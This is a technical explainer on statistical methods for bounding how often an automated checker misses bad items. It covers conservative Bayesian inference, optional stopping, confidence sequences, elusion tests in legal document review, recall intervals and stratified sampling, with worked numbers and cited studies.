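Suppose the old version missed 4 of 1,000 known bad items. With a uniform prior, the miss rate then has a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 997. If the new version catches all 300 of its test items, the parameters become 5 and 1,297. The 95% upper credible bound on the miss rate is 0.70%, compared with 0.99% from the new tests alone.

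This update treats the old tests as if they had been run on the new checker, but retraining may have fixed some weaknesses and introduced others. If the new version's true miss rate is 1%, it has a 42% chance of missing two or fewer of the 300 items, and the "95%" bound will then be below 1%. A common precaution is to discount the old data. Counting them at a tenth of their weight, as 0.4 misses in 100 tests, gives a bound of 0.93%. This removes most of the risk of using the old data, but also most of the benefit.

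People can also build a prior from a couple of judgements. Winkler and colleagues compare an X-ray contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000 with a new agent that has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. They suppose an expert expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure its risk is below 0.75%. A Beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits these judgements, and updating it with the 167 patients gives an upper bound of 0.11%.

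The prior is supposedly equivalent to data from only 28 patients, but its shape produces this sixteenfold reduction. The fitted distribution gives about a two-thirds chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million. The expert never said this. It follows from the choice of a Beta distribution, and the data could not correct it because no patients had reactions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

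Researchers in software reliability developed conservative Bayesian inference so that an assessor does not have to specify a full prior distribution. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, for instance 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives to the claim being assessed.

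Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that the worst prior has just two points. Call the stated rate ε, the prior confidence in it θ, and the bound to be claimed p, with p above ε. After a clean test, the least favourable place for the θ share of probability is exactly at ε, where a clean test is least impressive. The least favourable place for the rest is just above p, where a checker that fails the claim has its best chance of passing the test. The confidence in the claim is then

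θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With ε = 0.1%, this gives:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | 95% bound after no misses in 300 | Clean tests needed for a bound of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.35% | 83 |
| 50% | 1.08% | 326 |
| 10% | 1.80% | 569 |
| Exact bound, no prior | 0.99% | 299 |

The savings in the first row come mostly from the prior, because an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.1% needs little evidence to become 95% sure that it is at most 1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved good enough in long use. No amount of clean testing supports a bound below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower than ε.

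A RAND Corporation study calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. Starting from a uniform prior reduces this by one mile. In a later analysis, someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while someone 10% confident of this would need 476 million.

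After one miss, the least favourable place for the θ share is as close to zero as the assessor allows, because a nearly perfect checker would hardly ever produce a miss. If the assessor allows zero itself, that miss reduces the confidence to zero, so the assessor also has to state a floor. With 90% prior confidence in a 0.1% bound and a floor of 1 in 100,000, 300 tests without a miss give 99.3% confidence in a 1% bound, but one miss in 300 reduces that to 15%. With a uniform prior, the confidence after one miss would still be about 80%.

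The method can also handle a new version without assuming it is as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues suppose that version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles and that the assessor is 99% sure version B is no worse. B then needs 19 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, B needs 170 million, far more than A did, because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in A's design but can judge B only by comparison with A.

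Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst (most conservative) prior changes with the evidence, the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the quantity of interest. For the clean test of 300 above, the worst prior for a 1% bound places the doubtful 10% of probability at a miss rate just over 1%. The worst prior for the expected miss rate places that 10% near 0.45%. Using the first prior to estimate the expected miss rate gives an answer that is too optimistic.

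### When the log does not record the type of failure

The guarantee also depends on how detailed the data are. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that reviews a self-driving car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can miss a dangerous plan or raise a false alarm over a safe one. Both error rates are fractions of all the monitor's decisions, so the miss rate is an undetected-error rate. The assessor is 90% confident that the two rates total at most about 1 in 9 billion, and wants 95% confidence in an upper bound on the sum.

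Whether the log distinguishes the two types makes no difference as long as nothing fails. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions. How many more clean decisions would restore the lost confidence?

| What the log records | What the assessor assumes | Further clean decisions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One failure, type unknown | A floor on the total failure rate, or on each type | about 10 billion |
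| One failure, type known | A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ on each type | about 10 trillion |
| One failure, type known | A floor on the total only | no number is enough |

In the last row, the stated beliefs allow a prior in which a good monitor never raises a false alarm, and all its rare failures are misses. One false alarm then reduces the probability that the monitor is good to zero, and no number of clean decisions can raise it again. Hardly anyone would hold such a prior, so the result mainly shows that the assessor has stated too little. Setting a tiny minimum probability for each type of failure is enough to make recovery possible.

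The thousandfold gap between the first two rows is more worrying. An assessor whose log doesn't record the failure's type would take 10 billion as the most cautious answer, but the figure could be a thousand times higher if the type were known. For such logs, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every way the failures could divide between the types and keeping the lowest confidence. Recording misses and false alarms separately from the start takes less work.

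### The case for doing without a prior

Frequentists reply that the exact bound needs no prior. Its 95% guarantee holds whatever the true miss rate is, and two people with opposite opinions of the checker will calculate the same bound. Credible bounds don't have this guarantee. If the true rate is just above 0.64%, a checker will miss nothing in 300 tests 15% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound of 0.64% will then be too low.

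Simulations can make a prior look more reliable than it is for rare errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that uniform-prior intervals had close to their stated coverage even for very small AI evaluations, but they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assume. That choice guarantees good average coverage and produces few rates close to zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested fixed rates instead and found that Jeffreys and Wilson intervals performed best overall on pass-or-fail data. The lowest rate tested was 2%, and the samples had at most 100 items, so the results are little help with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

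Bayesians answer that decisions don't need a guarantee about repeated samples, and that a cautious figure can be the wrong one to pass on. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when coauthor Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three upper bound on the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gave her a less than 2% chance of having the disorder. Using the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice instead raised the chance to 5.3%. The conservative bound had overstated the false-positive rate and so understated her risk.

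A team deciding whether to run more tests, or how much to spend on a second checker, should use what it knows about earlier versions and work with the whole posterior. When others have to rely on a claim, the report should give the exact bound first, with any Bayesian figure beside it. The prior should be written down before testing begins, because a vendor who picks it after a test with no misses can get almost any bound below 0.99%.

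## What changes when testing continues until a miss appears?

A tester can make the bound look better by choosing a prior after seeing the results or by choosing when to stop. The team that planned 300 tests to show a miss rate below 1% and then saw one miss might decide to run another 174, because the fixed-sample formula gives an upper bound of 1% for one miss in 474 tests.

Suppose the true miss rate is just over 1%. The first 300 tests contain no misses 4.9% of the time, and the team then falsely claims that the rate is at most 1%. If the team runs 174 more tests whenever the first 300 contain exactly one miss, it also makes the false claim when those extra tests contain none. This adds 2.6 percentage points, so the chance of a false claim is 7.5% instead of 5%. If the team is willing to extend testing up to four times, allowing one more miss each time, the chance is about 12%.

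A tester who can keep testing indefinitely is certain to reach a false result eventually. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, derive this from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its true value. They study algorithms that simulate a system, calculate an interval for some probability, and collect more data if the interval is too wide. Most earlier papers on the problem reused the full confidence level each time the interval was calculated, and Kueffner and colleagues conclude that this invalidates those papers' proofs.

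### Stopping at the first miss

Recalculating the exact bound after each test does no harm until a miss appears, but it causes problems if testing continues after that. If the true miss rate is 1%, the bound drops below it only after 299 tests without a miss. The chance of that is 5%, however often the tester recalculates the bound.

Inverse sampling avoids it by making the miss the stopping point. J. B. S. Haldane first discussed the design in 1945, according to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008). Testers run known bad items through the checker until it misses one. If the miss comes at trial 500, the upper bound is the miss rate at which so late a first miss would happen 5% of the time. The first miss comes at trial 500 or later exactly when the first 499 tests are clean, so

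(1 − p)^499 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/499) = 0.60%

When testing stops at the first miss and that miss comes on trial 500, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.60%. The fixed-sample formula for 1 miss in 500 gives about 0.95%. Each bound is correct for its own design. At a miss rate of 0.60%, a fixed run of 500 tests produces one miss or none about 20% of the time, because the miss can fall on any of the 500 trials. Under inverse sampling, testing reaches trial 500 only if the first 499 trials have no miss, which happens about 5% of the time at that rate. A first miss at trial 40 would have ended testing with a bound of 7.4%.

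The same argument works for testers who wait for a later miss, a design that Bai and Lam call targeted stopping. They drop the last trial along with its miss and compute the fixed-sample bound from the rest. If the third miss comes at trial N, for example, they use the bound for two misses in N − 1 tests. This works only if they chose the design beforehand. A team that planned 500 tests and saw its only miss on the last one must still report a bound of 0.95%.

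### Why the stopping rule matters to frequentists but not to Bayesians

The testers' plans change the bound even though the checker behaved identically in both designs, with 499 catches and then a miss. This happens because a frequentist bound depends on results that did not occur. Calculating it requires adding up the probabilities of all the results at least as favourable as the observed one, and the design determines which results those are.

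Bayesian updating uses only the probability of the observed result at each possible miss rate p. For one miss in a fixed run of 500 tests, that probability is 500 × p × (1 − p)^499. For a first miss at test 500 under inverse sampling, it is p × (1 − p)^499. The factor of 500 doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.94% under either design.

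Many Bayesians consider this a decisive advantage. Frequentists reply that their 95% describes a procedure, and that the two procedures would have given different bounds in other runs. The Bayesian advantage also depends on the prior. Suppose a team tests until its 95% credible bound falls below 1%, then claims that the miss rate is below 1%. If it does this with many checkers whose miss rates follow the prior, at least 95% of its claims will be true. But for a checker whose true rate is just over 1%, every claim is false, and the team gets another chance to make one each time it recalculates the bound.

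### Bounds that hold at every look

Frequentists can also allow for repeated looks at the data. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that watch a stream of decisions, such as a bank's loans, and update an interval after each one. The paper distinguishes two guarantees. A pointwise interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one time chosen in advance. The stronger, uniform guarantee is a 95% chance that all the intervals, including future ones, contain the true value. Statisticians call a series of intervals with the uniform guarantee a confidence sequence, and its upper ends are anytime-valid bounds.

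One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler for each candidate miss rate p. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on the test results at odds that are fair if p is the true rate. In that case, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. We permanently reject p once its gambler reaches $20, and the highest rate not yet rejected is the 95% upper bound. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected, so the bound holds under any stopping rule.

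The gambler has to decide what to bet on. One option is to spread the dollar evenly over all possible miss rates, which after k misses in n tests gives a wealth of

1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)]

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n. The even spread works like a uniform prior, but the guarantee doesn't require the prior to be right. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022), which credits the idea of confidence sequences to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967, points out that the intervals are valid whatever prior one chooses. A poor choice only makes them wider.

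| Result so far | Fixed-sample exact bound | Anytime-valid bound (even spread) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No misses in 300 | 0.99% | 2.9% |
| 1 miss in 500 | 0.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 misses in 300 | 2.6% | 4.9% |

A gambler who instead bets everything on the checker being perfect has (1 − p)^(−n) dollars after n clean tests. That reaches $20 just when the ordinary exact bound falls to p, so while every test is clean, looking at the results after each one doesn't loosen the bound. However, the first miss wipes out the stake, and the bound can never improve after that.

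In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study automated checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task properly. On the same set of real tests, the upper bound on how often the checks pass bad work rose from 6.6% with a fixed-sample method to 19.2% with an anytime-valid one. They recommend quoting the higher figure for a test collection that will keep growing.

A team that expects only a few looks can get a tighter bound by dividing the 5% among them in advance. With two looks at 2.5% each, it could claim a miss rate below 1% after 368 clean tests, or after 555 tests with one miss. The first look requires 69 more clean tests than the fixed plan, but the team can continue after a miss and still make a valid claim. When the number of looks is large or unknown, a confidence sequence usually works better. Kueffner and colleagues' tool, which uses confidence sequences,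 needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

### Proving part of the answer

Random testing spends most of its effort on ordinary inputs, where a proof might show that nothing can go wrong. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, September 2026) combines random testing with proof in a tool called DiSE, which divides a program's possible inputs into regions. In each region, DiSE either uses an automated solver to try to prove that the program always behaves the same way or runs the program on random inputs.

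The margin of error adds the sampling uncertainty in each sampled region, weighted by how often real inputs fall there, to the share of inputs in regions that DiSE has neither settled by proof nor sampled. At each step, DiSE takes whichever action should reduce this total most for the effort it takes. Since earlier results determine where it samples and when it stops, it uses a confidence sequence in each sampled region and divides the allowed error among those regions.

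Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor with a fault that can appear only when the input is 50 or more. Inputs that large occur in about 0.57% of uses. One solver query rules out the fault for all smaller inputs. DiSE can then sample only from the larger inputs, where each run is about 176 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input.

A proof that covers most inputs can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed to meet a strict target. Showing by sampling alone that a program fails less than once in a billion uses takes about 3 billion clean runs. If a proof covers all but a millionth of the inputs, about 3,000 clean runs on the remaining inputs are enough, plus some extra to allow stopping at any time.

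The results on existing programs were more mixed. Among 126 programs from a software verification competition, DiSE found the exact rate for 59, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof alone. But plain sampling with a fixed number of runs gave a narrower interval on 62 of the 126, and its median margin was 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for DiSE. The researchers had also narrowed 601 programs to these 126 by removing those that the tool could not handle, had no variable input, crashed or ran too long. The guarantee assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs in use. For now, the method suits a checker made of explicit rules over whole numbers and is far from able to handle a language model.

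### Tests that pass only on zero misses

Many acceptance tests, including the elusion test used in legal review, avoid the question of when to stop by fixing the sample size and allowing no misses. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, argues that such tests take little effort but usually reject work that is good enough.

Suppose a document review must find at least 70% of the responsive documents, which make up 1% of the collection. The missed documents can then be at most 0.3% of the collection, and about the same share of the documents set aside. Dimm allows a 2.5% chance of passing an inadequate review, so reviewers must read about 1,200 of the set-aside documents and find nothing responsive. In general, if a share ρ of the collection is responsive, they must read about 12/ρ documents. Estimating recall directly to within five percentage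 points takes about 400 responsive documents, so reviewers would have to read about 400/ρ documents, or 40,000 here.

The test passes a review with 90% recall only 29% of the time, and a review needs about 94% recall to have an even chance of passing. Reviewers who fail can't just draw another sample, because repeating the test until it passes raises the chance of accepting bad work. The result can also depend on one borderline document, which reviewers may overlook when almost every document they see is irrelevant.

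Dimm's alternative draws from the whole collection and stops early when the answer is clear. For a dividing line of 75% recall, the rules are:

| Responsive documents found so far | Reject if the review had found at most | Accept if it had found at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 14 | 24 |
| 50 | 32 | 43 |
| 100 | 69 | 82 |
| 200 | 145 | 156 |
| 400 | 300 | 301 |

If the result falls between the two limits, reviewers continue to the next stage. Dimm chose the limits so that, across all five stages, a review with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing and one with recall above 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. A review with 90% recall needs about 50 responsive documents on average, which means reading about 5,000 documents at 1% prevalence. That is about four times the work of the zero-miss test, but the review almost always passes. Dimm puts the typical effort at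 100/ρ or 200/ρ, with a minimum of 25/ρ.

The multi-stage test gives a decision but no estimate of recall. If a review stops after finding 24 of the first 25 documents, 96% is not a valid estimate of its recall, because a lucky start makes early acceptance more likely. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) deals with this bias by taking a random sample of relevant documents and fixing in advance how many of them the review must find before it stops. Estimates that use only that fixed number remain valid.

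The zero-miss test is useful when a checker is far better than it needs to be, so Dimm is too harsh in calling it useless. Showing a miss rate below 1% this way takes 299 tests without a miss. A checker has an even chance of passing if its true miss rate is about 0.23%, and a 90% chance if the rate is about 0.035%. Developers who expect a miss rate that low can save a lot of work by using the zero-miss test.

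### Counting again after a repair

A miss often leads developers to repair the checker. Suppose the checker missed 3 of 300 items, and the developers fix the cause and rerun the same 300 without a miss. The exact formula would give a bound of 0.99%, but the developers used those items to choose the repair, so the items are no longer a random sample of what the new version will face.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how misleading such a rerun can be. They deliberately damaged finished work and found 47 defects in their automated checks. After they repaired the defects, the checks passed none of 171 damaged items, which gave an upper bound of 2.2% on the miss rate. The researchers then froze the checks and damaged the work in new ways, for example by leaving a document's headings and deleting the text beneath them. The checks passed 14 of 60 such items, or 23%. Three of the 14 came from a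 flaw that the researchers had fixed in one check but not in similar ones. Since the new damage targeted a suspected weakness, 23% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use either, but it shows that the clean rerun was weak evidence about unfamiliar errors.

Using fresh items solves that problem but leaves open what to do with the earlier results. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers this question for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the software fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, which requires 4,603 demands in a row without a failure. After a failure, engineers have to remove the fault, and one proposal was to then start the same test again. Littlewood and Wright objected that this ignores the earlier failure. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in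 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so with enough attempts it would pass even if nobody fixed anything.

They propose adding up all the demands and failures instead. With a uniform prior, the software needs 6,635 demands in total if one fails and 8,402 if two do. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the software therefore needs 5,635 more demands without a failure, but if it comes on the 4,602nd, only 2,033 more. As a frequentist test, this rule has the same flaw as the team's extra 174 tests. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing with up to two failures is about 2%, twice the intended 1%.

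Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a probability of surviving a given number of future demands without a failure. An 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands also requires 4,602 failure-free demands at first, but a single failure raises the required total to 9,681. The test after that failure is therefore always longer than the original one, even if the failure came late.

Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious in that it gives no credit for removing a fault. But a repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, and Littlewood and Wright say their model doesn't allow for this. Anyone who counts a checker's successes from before a repair should state the assumption that the repair made it no worse at catching the kinds of items it used to catch.

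*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using everything known about the old version as a prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new version is certainly no worse. For example, suppose the old checker is equally likely to be perfect or to miss 1% of bad items. The repair cuts the 1% to 0.3% and leaves a perfect checker perfect. After 300 tests without a miss, the old prior gives an expected miss rate of 0.047%, but the correct figure is 0.087%. This is because a checker with a 0.3% miss rate is much more likely than one with a 1% miss rate to pass 300 tests without a miss, so the tests are weaker evidence that the new checker is perfect.

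The value of the old successes therefore depends on the assessor's other beliefs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% sure in each season that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving situations. Given those beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software changes for future work, so there is no reason to expect old successes to count for more than this after a checker is repaired.

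## How can misses be found so that they can be counted?

Every bound so far starts from a count of misses and a number of chances to miss. Testers have three main ways to get these counts. They can read a random sample of the items that the checker passed, label a random sample of all items, or plant known bad items and see how many the checker flags.

The choice determines which rate they can bound. In the running example, the checker flagged 2,000 of 100,000 outputs, 980 of them bad, and passed the other 98,000, including 20 bad ones. If testers happen to find no misses, the upper bounds are:

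| What testers examine | Rate they can bound | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 random passed outputs | False omission rate | 0.1% |
| 3,000 random outputs, flagged or passed | Undetected-error rate | 0.1% |
| The 30 or so bad outputs among those 3,000 | Miss rate | 9.5% |
| 300 planted errors | Miss rate for errors like the planted ones | 1% |

Labelling a random sample of all outputs is the simplest plan, because testers can estimate all three rates from one sample. But it takes a lot of labelling when bad outputs are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, testers have to label about 30,000 outputs to find 300 bad ones.

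Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, had this problem with the classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail messages into categories such as travel and invoices. In their illustrative example, editors label 5,000 random emails, but only 246 belong to the target category. The classifier misses 108 of those, so its miss rate is 44%, give or take 6 percentage points. The team wanted a margin of 5 points and planned to repeat the measurement as often as every two weeks, so it needed a cheaper design.

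### Reading a sample of what the checker passed

Lawyers usually use an elusion test, which samples only the documents that their search set aside. In the Deal Genius case, a court order of January 2023 required the company to rerun its searches of five people's email and then test what the searches had left behind. Deal Genius handed over 54 documents in March. It had sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 others it had set aside and found two relevant ones.

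The elusion rate of 0.08% therefore meant about 490 missed documents. The exact upper bound is 0.26%, or about 1,550. In the *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, the special master, Favro, applied the 0.08% to 662,502 documents and got 530. The pile had grown to that size by June, and Deal Genius did not explain why. The sample provides no evidence about any documents added to the pile after reviewers drew the sample.

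The miss rate depends on how many relevant documents Deal Genius had found. If we count only the 54, and 490 were missed, the miss rate is 90%. But the company had also produced well over 2,000 documents after the special master found its earlier searches incomplete. If 2,000 of those were relevant, the miss rate was about 20%, with an upper bound of about 44%.

Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that samples of about 2,400 documents are common in legal agreements because lawyers often ask for "95% ± 2%". A sample of 2,399 documents is always enough to keep an exact 95% interval within two percentage points of the estimate. Oard and Webber point out that this target specifies how precise the estimate must be but not how high a rate would be acceptable. Favro mentions that parties might agree to stop searching if elusion is below 2%. In this case, a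 2% rate would have meant about 11,800 missed documents.

The 28 relevant documents found later came from a search term that the other side proposed. A targeted search like this can find far more misses than a random sample for the same effort, but its result can't be used to estimate the total, because it covered only places where misses seemed likely. It gives only a minimum, here 30 missed documents including the two from the sample. Favro sensibly ordered Deal Genius to review another 50 documents from a second new search, since reading 50 documents takes very little effort whatever the true elusion rate is.

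### From the false omission rate to the miss rate

Suppose the checker passed N items and caught F bad ones, and the upper bound on the false omission rate is u. At most u × N of the passed items are then bad, so

miss rate ≤ u × N / (u × N + F)

If a sample of 3,000 passed outputs contains no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 98/1,078, or about 9%. If it contains one miss, the limit on the expected count in the sample rises from 3.00 to 4.74, which allows up to 155 misses in total and a miss rate of about 14%. With two misses, the bound is about 17%. The true miss rate is 2%, but a sample of 3,000 contains only 0.6 misses on average, too few to show it.

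A bound on the share of bad items missed depends on the number caught as well as on the sample. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, describes two reviews that each set aside 100,000 documents. In both, a sample of 383 of those documents contains five responsive ones, so the 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 400 to 3,000. The first review found 30,000 responsive documents, so its recall (the share of all responsive documents that it found) is between 91% and 99%. The second found only 4,000, so its recall could be from 57% to 91%.

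It is therefore better to choose the acceptable miss rate first and calculate the sample size from it. If the second review must reach 75% recall, it can miss at most 1,333 documents, or 1.33% of those set aside. ACEDS calculates that a sample of 1,078 with no more than seven responsive documents would be enough to show this. The calculation assumes a true elusion rate of 0.65%, at which the sample would contain seven responsive documents on average. A review with that elusion rate would still fail the test about 40% of the time, so a careful team would plan for a larger sample.

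In the running example, to show that the checker misses at most 5% of bad outputs, we must show that it passed no more than 52 of them. That takes a sample of about 5,700 passed outputs with no bad ones among them. The checker actually passed 20 bad outputs, so a sample of that size has only about a 30% chance of containing none.

### Why recall needs an interval of its own

So far we have treated the 980 caught outputs as a known number, which is right only if somebody has labelled everything the checker flagged. Often people label only a sample of the flagged items, as they do with the unflagged ones. Recall is then the estimated number of bad items caught, divided by that number plus the estimated number missed. Both estimates are uncertain, so an interval for elusion alone is not enough to bound recall.

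*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it doesn't retrieve. Its recall is therefore 25%. Reviewers read a sample of 100 documents from each group. Their estimate of recall averages 31%, which is too high because the estimate jumps when the sample of unretrieved documents contains unusually few relevant ones. About 5% of the time that sample contains none, and the estimate is 100%.

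Webber points out that this creates a bad incentive. People who evaluate their own search and report only the estimate do better with a smaller sample, because it is less likely to contain a missed document.

The normal approximation is as unreliable for recall as it is for a single rate. In a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference, where research teams competed to find documents for mock lawsuits, it gave one team a recall interval that reached 107%. Another search by the same team had an estimated recall of 86.5%, with a normal interval of 83% to 90%. Webber's preferred method gave 62% to 88% from the same data, so the team might have missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

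Webber's method uses separate Bayesian posteriors for the number of relevant documents in the retrieved and unretrieved piles. It draws a number from each, calculates the recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In simulations modelled on large legal searches, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the normal approximation. However, Webber aimed for good average coverage, and says anyone who needs guaranteed minimum coverage should use an exact method.

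A cautious guarantee divides the allowed 5% chance of error between the two unknowns, the number of bad outputs caught and the number missed. Suppose testers read 500 of the 2,000 flagged outputs and find 245 bad ones. With 97.5% confidence, the checker caught at least 890 bad outputs. If testers also read a sample of 3,000 passed outputs and find no bad ones, the checker missed at most about 120, with the same confidence. The miss rate is therefore at most 120/1,010, or 12%, compared with 9% when testers had labelled everything the checker flagged.

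Most of the labelling effort should go to the passed items, because that is where most of the uncertainty is. Shang and colleagues derive the best split when both piles are sampled. The ratio of flagged to passed labels should be

√(odds that a passed item is bad / odds that a flagged item is bad)

In the running example this ratio is about 1 to 69, so testers with time for 3,000 labels would use only 43 on flagged outputs. The formula relies on a normal approximation that needs at least five or ten items in every cell of the table, and on a guess at the rates testers are trying to measure, so it is useful for planning but not for calculating the bound. Webber found that giving 20% of the labels to the retrieved pile worked reasonably well over a range of cases, which makes it a safer choice for a team that knows little in advance.

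### Misses that never reach the passed pile

An elusion sample can also miss errors that people make. In many legal reviews, software ranks the documents, people read the highest-ranked ones, and the review stops when few of those are responsive. The elusion sample comes only from the documents that nobody read, so it can't include a responsive document that a reviewer wrongly marked as irrelevant, even though the other side never receives that document.

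ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a collection of five million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Estimated responsive, after sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read and marked responsive | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who samples only the unread pile would assume the 250,000 is correct and calculate a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles gives an estimate of 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

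An adviser to plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that article and chose these figures to make the point, but the article also cites real cases. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported on a review that had 100% recall according to its elusion sample. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the reviewers had marked each document, and this second sample gave a recall of 64%. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement about borderline documents. Courts have nevertheless accepted the argument. In litigation over insulin prices, a judge rejected a plan to sample only the unread documents and ordered samples from the full collection.

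The same gap can occur when people review an automated checker's alerts. In the running example, 980 of the flagged outputs were bad. If reviewers had wrongly cleared 5% of those, 49 bad outputs would have been released in addition to the 20 that the checker passed. Bounding errors in released outputs therefore requires a sample from everything released, including outputs that a person cleared.

### Deciding when a review may stop

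A team can also use a sample of known bad items to decide when to stop checking. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* derives such a rule, the quantile binomial confidence bound. Before the review, a separate group reads random documents until it has r relevant ones. The main review then continues until it has found j of those r.

Suppose the target is 80% recall. If the review has so far found less than 80% of all relevant documents, each document in the sample has a less than 80% chance of being among those found. The chance that the review has found all 14 of a sample of 14 is then below 0.8^14, or 4.4%. With 13 documents it could be as high as 5.5%, so 14 is the smallest sample that gives 95% confidence. For larger samples, j is the smallest number that a review at 80% recall would reach no more than 5% of the time:

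| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Average recall when it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

This is another form of the exact upper bound on the miss rate, since no misses in 14, one in 22 and two in 30 all give a bound just under 20%. Many reviewers instead stop as soon as they have found 80% of the sample, or 24 documents out of 30. Reviews that follow that rule stop before reaching 80% recall about 61% of the time.

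A larger sample takes more work to label but lets the review stop sooner. The last relevant documents are usually the hardest to find, so stopping sooner can save a lot of reading. In simulated reviews of one topic, the worst case with a sample of 14 took 14 times as much work as the worst case with a sample of 30.

Testers can also use the rule to set the threshold of a checker that gives each output a suspicion score. They take 30 randomly chosen bad outputs that were not used to build the checker and lower the threshold until it flags 28 of them. They can then be 95% confident that the checker will flag at least 80% of such outputs. To be equally confident of a miss rate of 1% or less, they would need 299 bad outputs and a threshold low enough to flag them all.

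### Sampling more where the checker was least sure

Misses are seldom spread evenly over the passed items, so it makes sense to sample more heavily where they are likely. Stratified sampling does this by dividing the items into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Oard and Webber consider a collection of 500,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. A search retrieves 5,000 documents, including half of the relevant ones. If reviewers read 2,400 documents chosen at random from the whole collection, their estimate of the number of relevant documents has a 95% chance of falling between 3,172 and 7,190. If they draw 240 of the 2,400 from the retrieved documents and the rest from the others, the range narrows by a quarter, to between 3,583 and 6,622. Drawing half from the retrieved documents removes nearly all of that gain.

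Because the strata have different sampling rates, each miss has to count for a different number. Suppose 4,000 of the 98,000 passed outputs scored just below the checker's threshold. Testers read 1,500 of these borderline outputs and 1,500 of the other 94,000, and find six misses, all borderline. Each of the six stands for 4,000/1,500, or 2.67 misses. A miss in the larger group would have stood for 62.7. The estimate is

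6 × 2.67 + 0 × 62.7 = 16 misses

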